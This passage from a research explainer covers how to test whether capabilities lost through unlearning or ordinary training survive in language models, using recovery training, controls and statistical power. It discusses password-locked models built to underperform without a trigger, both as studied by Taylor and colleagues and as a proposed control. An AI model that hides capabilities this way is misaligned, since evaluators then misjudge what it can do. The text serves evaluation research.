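A wide search can also fail. SpecDef kept working at every learning rate tested when the rescaling was strong enough, and against three optimisers designed to cope with steep or uneven losses. Rosati and colleagues prove that this kind of slowing can always be reversed, but doing so makes the model larger and requires knowing what to look for. If a tester varied only the usual settings, the model would seem unable to learn the material.

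Sometimes recovery requires a different procedure. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) reports that the usual relearning tests failed to restore categories that image classifiers had unlearned. Images from a forgotten category still formed clusters in the network's features, and a method built around those clusters restored accuracy. The researchers warn that a model is not necessarily safe because the usual tests fail to restore a category. But a network that had never seen the category might form similar clusters from general visual features, so the new method needs a never-exposed control before its success can count as evidence of latency.

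### Reporting a failed recovery

When recovery training has no effect, a useful report gives the full budget, including the examples, passes, learning rates, optimisers and data formats that the researchers tried. It also gives how much capability the same procedure recovered in the positive controls, and the smallest effect that the test could have detected.

That smallest effect can be surprisingly large. Suppose researchers compare a faded model with a never-exposed one on $n$ multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives an accuracy of $c$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, they need a true difference of about

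$$\delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2c(1-c)}{n}}.$$

With 157 four-option questions, the number in each of Deeb and Roger's test sets, $\delta$ is about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 questions it is about 5.

The procedure may also bring back only some of what a model has stored. Let $r$ be the share of hidden facts that it restores in the positive control. Each restored fact raises the chance of a right answer from $c$ to 1, so the smallest share of surviving facts that the test could reliably detect is

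$$s_{\min} = \frac{\delta}{r(1-c)}.$$

| | Control regains 80% of hidden facts | Control regains 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 157 questions | 23% | 46% |
| 1,000 questions | 9% | 18% |

In the worst of these cases, a model that still stored over two fifths of the facts would have a good chance of being mistaken for one that had lost them all. These figures are rough and somewhat optimistic, because they don't account for differences between training seeds and are based on the assumption that faded facts are as easy to restore as those in the control.

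Comparing the two models question by question can make the test more sensitive. Taylor and colleagues used one such comparison, McNemar's test, to check that their locked models were underperforming. They required a statistically significant gap of at least ten points between scores with and without the password on 100 questions. McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the two conditions disagree. If the password corrects 15 answers and spoils 5, the ten-point gap is significant, with a p-value of about 0.04. If it corrects 20 and spoils 10, the gap is the same but the p-value is about 0.10. A report should therefore include both counts as well as the difference.

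A report on a hypothetical set of faded facts might read: "We tried up to 500 examples, five learning rates and two answer formats, with three seeds each. The faded model never did detectably better than a never-exposed model given the same search. The procedure restored 80% of the hidden facts in our positive controls, and with 157 questions it would probably have detected a difference if at least a quarter of the faded facts had survived." A reader can then see that a smaller share, such as a tenth, might still be there.

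## Applying the controls to capabilities lost in ordinary training

Researchers who study ordinary forgetting usually want to prevent it, so their experiments tend to include only some of these controls. Their results can still provide a good deal of evidence about latency, particularly when the lost material is too arbitrary to guess.

### Spurious forgetting

The birthday experiment by Zheng and colleagues has the best recovery test of this kind, because the retraining questions did not reveal the test answers. They ran the same recovery at checkpoints throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Their main experiment had no separately trained never-exposed model, but the floor is easy to calculate because they drew each person's details at random from lists of, for example, 100 majors, 200 birth cities and 300 universities. A model that knew nothing about a person would name the right major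 1% of the time and the right university even less often. The city where someone worked depended on the employer and may have been easier to guess. Recovery to 96% is so far above this floor that adding a never-exposed model would hardly change the conclusion.

The scores before and after recovery use different measures. The fall to about 10% is in the probability of the answer's first token, while the 96% counts only complete answers. Complete answers are harder, so comparing the two figures if anything understates the recovery. First-token probability can also overstate a model's recall, since 115 of the 300 university names begin with "University of".

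Zheng and colleagues also trained LLaMa-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in turn. The table shows its scores on three of them, in per cent:

| After task | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance detection (task 1) | 38 | 37 | 44 | 0 | 42 | 43 | 46 |
| Finance (task 2) | 71 | 30 | 37 | 0 | 62 | 67 | 56 |
| Science questions (task 5) | – | – | – | 59 | 25 | 22 | 24 |

The finance score dropped to zero after the science questions and rose to 62% after a round of arithmetic. The task is to say which of three positions a central-bank statement takes, so guessing in the right format would score about a third. A score of zero suggests the model had stopped answering in the expected form. The later score of 62% is well above what the model would get by regaining the format and guessing.

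The model might have scored close to 62% on the finance task without ever training on it, because it was already a capable chat model and judging the tone of a statement is a fairly general skill. A copy trained on the other tasks but not on finance would show how much of the score came from the earlier finance training. The science score never rebounded. Without recovery training aimed at science questions, we can't tell whether that capability was erased or is still suppressed.

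Freezing the lowest layers while the model learned about new people raised its final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. Freezing is useful for preventing forgetting, but this result is poor evidence that the forgotten knowledge was latent, because freezing could equally have protected knowledge that training would otherwise have erased.

Their formal definition of spurious forgetting has a related weakness. It requires performance to return after training on data that share no knowledge with the old task. This works well for facts such as birthdays, but a model that learns quickly could meet the definition for a general rule, such as refusing harmful requests, without having stored anything. Requiring the model to outperform one never trained on the old task, after the same training, would fix this.

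### Facts learned one after another

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then tested the model on the first nineteen facts. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when it had learned each fact from a repeated statement, and 46% when it had learned each from 24 varied examples.

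In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues independently varied the form of training for one old fact and for ten later ones. Accuracy on the old fact depended mostly on the form of the later facts. It was 44–48% when the later facts came as varied examples and 8–9% when they came as repeated statements, regardless of how the model had learned the old fact. Repeated statements also changed the weights more, which the experiment did not control for, so larger weight changes may explain part of the gap.

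The evidence of latency comes from 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition. In these cases, the median log-probability of the original statement was still 0.69 at the end, on a scale where 0 is its value before any training and 1 is its value just after the model learned the fact. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later, which suggests that newer facts were crowding out older ones.

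The 0.69 has no baseline from facts that the model never learned. Training on a series of invented facts may make any similar statement more probable. Suppose learning a fact raised its log-probability by 10 nats, and 6.9 of those remained at the end. If statements the model had never seen also rose by 5 nats over the whole series, only 1.9 nats would be specific to the fact. O'Neill and colleagues had already written 20 extra facts for another check, so they could have run this control with little extra work.

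The other check, for general damage, involved putting each extra fact in the prompt and asking the model to use it. Accuracy fell from 83% to 74% over the twenty rounds of training, and the average score on a small set of general tests fell from 81% to 62%. But these figures come from models trained on varied examples, whereas the 54 failures came from models trained on repeated statements, and those models may have suffered more damage.

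O'Neill and colleagues did no recovery training and acknowledge that they haven't shown the facts to be recoverable. The obvious next step is to retrain each model on half of its failed facts and test it on the rest. The 54 cases come from three runs, so each model would have only about nine facts for retraining and nine for testing. A longer series of facts would make the result much more precise.

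### Learning another model's style

Training on another model's answers can also weaken a model by accident. In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned several Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on other models' replies to general chat requests. The models mostly kept their scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test, but some became much worse at competition mathematics, which takes long reasoning. The researchers suspect that the training pushed these models into an unfamiliar style of reasoning that they used poorly.

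They then trained models on a mixture of examples, each labeled A or B in the system prompt. The models did badly under label B, which was paired with the damaging style, but kept their ability under label A. This showed, without any recovery training, that the ability was still in the weights, since a model can hardly learn mathematics from a one-letter label.

The labels may also have protected the ability. They gave the model a way to keep the new style separate, much as a password does in a password-locked model. Training on the same answers without labels might have done more lasting harm. The separation did not hold for Llama-70B when the researchers updated all the weights instead of a LoRA add-on, and the model became worse under both labels.

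For models trained without labels, the main evidence is how easily the ability returned. The researchers fine-tuned each weakened model on a small number of general chat replies that it had written before it was weakened, and this usually restored most of its mathematical ability. With full fine-tuning, the Qwen models recovered completely and Llama-70B only partly. The researchers argue that so little data can only bring out an existing ability. This is plausible because the replies were unrelated to the test problems, but they came from the unweakened model and could have passed on its way of reasoning.

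A second experiment partly controls for this. The researchers started each answer with some text from the original Qwen model and let another model continue. The weakened Qwen models improved much faster than Llama models did with the same help, so the improvement did not come only from the openings revealing the solutions. A similar control for recovery training would be to fine-tune the Llama models on Qwen's chat replies. If they improved at mathematics as much as the weakened Qwen models did, the models would be learning something from the replies.

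### Recovery through preference training

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned seven models with up to 80 billion parameters on mixtures containing legal or medical data and measured side effects with 28 benchmarks. After legal training, one 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a general-knowledge test but 16.4% lower on tests of how well its abilities held up across languages.

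Training on example answers caused the largest losses. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, caused smaller ones. When it followed training on example answers, it reversed some of the earlier losses.

Thede and colleagues measured every change against the original model, which serves as the ceiling. They also applied preference training directly to the original models, so its own effects are visible. They scored what a model can do separately from its default behaviour and its ability to follow formats, which makes it easier to spot an apparent recovery that is only a change of format.

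However, it cannot show that the returning capabilities were latent. The preference data contained 126,000 examples, more than twice the 60,000 used in the stage that caused the losses. Only 40% of them were legal or medical, and the rest may have included practice at the skills that came back. There was no never-exposed model, and it would be very hard to make one for abilities this broad.

The same models could provide better evidence. If most of the recovery happened within the first hundred preference examples, relearning would be a less likely explanation. Testing a language that appears nowhere in the preference data would also help, since those examples could not have taught its vocabulary. Thede and colleagues averaged three evaluations of each model, which reduces noise in the scores but not the variation between training runs.

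### Evidence from successive checkpoints

None of these losses happened during pretraining. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) planted facts in OLMo-1B, a public model, after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, then measured how quickly the model forgot them as pretraining continued. In most conditions, the scores at the earliest point were too unstable to give a reliable rate of forgetting. A forgetting curve alone also cannot show whether the knowledge is still recoverable.

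Two studies of fine-tuning show how easy it is to misread such a curve. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that accuracy on facts from pretraining collapsed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new people, and described much of the old knowledge as erased. Palit and colleagues later saw a similar collapse, but their model recovered many of the old facts without seeing them again.

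Palit and colleagues also found a case in which waiting for recall to recover would have wrongly suggested that the facts were lost. When they fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on facts about real products, its recall of old facts kept declining and never recovered by itself. But removing the strongest direction of change from each weight matrix restored most of those facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, so they checked that it had not merely undone the fine-tuning. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when it was equally accurate on the new ones.

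Luo and colleagues ran recovery training from a long series of checkpoints, but these came from fine-tuning on their artificial grammar. A randomly initialised network learned the simplest rules in very few steps. The fine-tuned models took longer from every checkpoint, even those where their internal representations were intact. Relearning a capability more slowly than a new network learns it therefore doesn't show that the capability is gone.

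### A full design for two pretraining checkpoints

Suppose a billion-parameter model could write short programs in a little-used programming language after 1,100 billion tokens of pretraining, but not after 1,300 billion. Nearly all the training text in that language came between 1,000 and 1,100 billion tokens. This case and all the results below are invented.

#### What to save and what to run again

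The developer needs three checkpoints: one from before the model was trained on the language (1,000 billion tokens), the pre-fade checkpoint (1,100 billion) and the faded model (1,300 billion). To restart training accurately, the developer also needs the optimiser state, the order of the data and the learning-rate schedule.

Testing the capability at a few checkpoints between the first and last would show whether the loss is stable. *Reawakening knowledge* (2024) trained Pythia-1B on the same 100 documents in the same order five times. During the second pass, the model recovered more than half of what it had forgotten about a document before it reached that document again. A capability measured at only two points might already have been recovering at the second.

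To produce the never-exposed model, the developer restarts from the checkpoint at 1,000 billion tokens, replaces all text in the language with an equal amount in other programming languages, and trains to 1,300 billion. The learning rates must stay the same because they can affect how much a model forgets. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), small models forgot less with a high learning rate in pretraining and a low one in fine-tuning. The developer should also search the first 1,000 billion tokens for the language, since stray forum posts may have taught the model some of it.

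This rerun covers 300 billion tokens, or 23% of the training so far, and takes about

$$6 \times 10^9 \times 3 \times 10^{11} = 1.8 \times 10^{21}$$

arithmetic operations. Having three faded and three never-exposed models would show how much the results depend on the training seed, but it would take five reruns and 1,500 billion tokens, more than the original training.

#### Positive controls that resemble fading

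The developer also needs models that fail the test but still have the capability. One option is to repeat the last 200 billion tokens of training with a small number of programs in the language mixed in, each preceded by a password. If the model can write such programs with the password but not without it, it certainly has the capability, though the continued training on these programs may make the capability unusually easy to recover.

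Luo and colleagues' experiments suggest a more realistic control. Luo and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with a constant pull towards the pretrained weights. The models stopped producing the deleted rules just as quickly, but with a strong enough pull, their internal representations of those rules survived throughout. To make this control, the developer could train from the pre-fade checkpoint with a similar pull. It would be harder to confirm that this model had kept the programming language, because a real language model has no known grammar to check against. The developer could use both controls, since the first is certain to have the capability and the second is closer to ordinary fading.

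#### What to fix in advance

The developer should write down these choices before giving the faded model any recovery training:

| Choice | In this example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 500 new problems, marked by running the programs | Lucky guesses are very rare |
| Recovery data | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 programs, with ten random draws of each number | Results depend on which programs the model sees |
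| Training | 16 passes, with the same search over five learning rates for every model, on problems outside the final test | No model gets a better search than another |
| Limit on learning | The never-exposed model may gain at most five points | This sets the example budget |
| Left-out material | Half of the language's functions appear only in a separate test | The recovery data cannot supply them |
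| Unrelated task | An invented notation for knitting patterns | It measures how fast each model learns in general |

Answers in the knitting notation should be about as long as the programs, and a trial on another model can show whether the notation is similarly hard.

#### Reading the results

The table gives the average scores, with two possible outcomes for the never-exposed model:

| Examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
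|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-fade checkpoint | 78% | 79% | 80% | 81% | 82% | 82% | 83% |
| Faded model | 5% | 14% | 31% | 49% | 62% | 68% | 72% |
| Never-exposed, slow learner | 5% | 5% | 6% | 7% | 9% | 17% | 33% |
| Never-exposed, fast learner | 5% | 8% | 19% | 38% | 55% | 64% | 70% |

The slow learner gains four points from eight examples and twelve from 16, so the budget is eight. At that point, the index that places the faded model between floor and ceiling is

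$$I(8) = \frac{62 - 9}{82 - 9} = 0.73.$$

The faded model reaches 31% with two examples, while the slow learner needs 32 examples to reach 33%. This is strong evidence that the faded model kept much of what it needs to write these programs, since only a very large difference in general learning speed could otherwise explain the result.

If the never-exposed model is the fast learner, the index after eight examples is only (62 − 55)/(82 − 55), or 0.26. The faded model has gained 57 points and the fast learner 50, so fast learning explains most of the faded model's return. The budget also drops to one example, after which the faded model has gained nine points and the fast learner three. These results are only weak evidence of latency.

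The lower index is also much less certain. If the never-exposed model's score were off by up to five points in either direction, the lower index could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.38, while the slow learner's would stay between 0.71 and 0.74.

The knitting task could weaken the second result further. The fast learner would need about 14 examples to reach 62%, while the faded model needs eight, which gives apparent savings of 43%. If the faded model learned the knitting notation from 30 examples and the fast learner needed 50, dividing 8/14 by 30/50 would give 0.95, so the corrected savings would be only 5%.

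The left-out functions might still show whether the capability was latent. Suppose that after eight examples the faded model uses them correctly in 40% of the problems that require them, and the fast learner in 6%. The faded model must then have kept some of those functions' names and arguments, even though its overall learning speed is unremarkable. Probably any competent model picks up the syntax quickly, while the faded model's knowledge of the individual functions was latent. If the fast learner instead scored 38%, a good programmer could evidently guess the functions, and this test would add almost no evidence.

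The faded model might also have stayed at 9%, level with the slow learner. With 500 problems and scores that low, the test could reliably detect a lead of about five points. If both positive controls recovered well under the same training, the faded model's low score would be reasonable evidence that little of the capability survived. If only the password-locked control recovered, the procedure might be unable to find capabilities that had faded in a more ordinary way.

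### A cheaper version with public checkpoints

Someone who has only the public checkpoints can give the same recovery training to the faded model, the pre-fade checkpoint and the checkpoint from 1,000 billion tokens. The oldest checkpoint replaces the never-exposed model as the floor, although it may learn more slowly in general because it has had 300 billion fewer tokens of training.

Suppose it scores 20% after eight examples, which gives an index of 0.68. Even older checkpoints can help correct the floor. If the checkpoint at 600 billion tokens scores 8% and the one at 800 billion scores 14%, the score is rising by three points per 100 billion tokens. At that rate, a never-exposed model would reach 29% by 1,300 billion tokens, and the index would fall to 0.62. This estimate is rough because learning ability may not improve at a steady rate, particularly if the learning rate changes.

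The left-out functions are even more useful here, because using them depends less on the models learning at the same speed. The older checkpoint can still give some idea of how easy the functions are to guess, although a model with more training might guess better.

Palit and colleagues' edit would also work with two public checkpoints and no recovery data. The researcher would apply it to the change in weights between the pre-fade and faded checkpoints, again with a random direction for comparison. The evidence so far comes from facts lost during fairly short training, and 200 billion tokens of pretraining may change the weights in far more complicated ways. There is also a risk that even a partial subtraction puts back something from the older weights that the faded model had lost, since subtracting the whole change would recreate the pre-fade checkpoint.

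If the training data are public too, a researcher could extend the OLMo-1B experiment. They would train two copies of a checkpoint on different sets of invented facts, each serving as the other's control as in Zhou's experiment, and then continue training both on the ordinary data until recall faded. Recovery training on both sets would give a matched estimate of savings without a very long rerun. This experiment would show how well the model keeps recently learned facts, but not whether it kept the programming language.

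The public checkpoints cannot show that text in the language made the difference. Between 1,000 and 1,300 billion tokens, the model was also trained on other code, manuals and mathematics, any of which could have helped it learn an unfamiliar language faster. If the true never-exposed model also learned quickly, the full design would give an index of 0.26, while the checkpoint-only design would still give 0.62 or 0.68, and the recovery curves would not reveal the mistake. A single public run also cannot show how much the result would vary if the developer trained the model again. The researcher could claim only, from the recovery curves alone, that the faded model learns the language faster than an earlier checkpoint that had not yet been trained on it.
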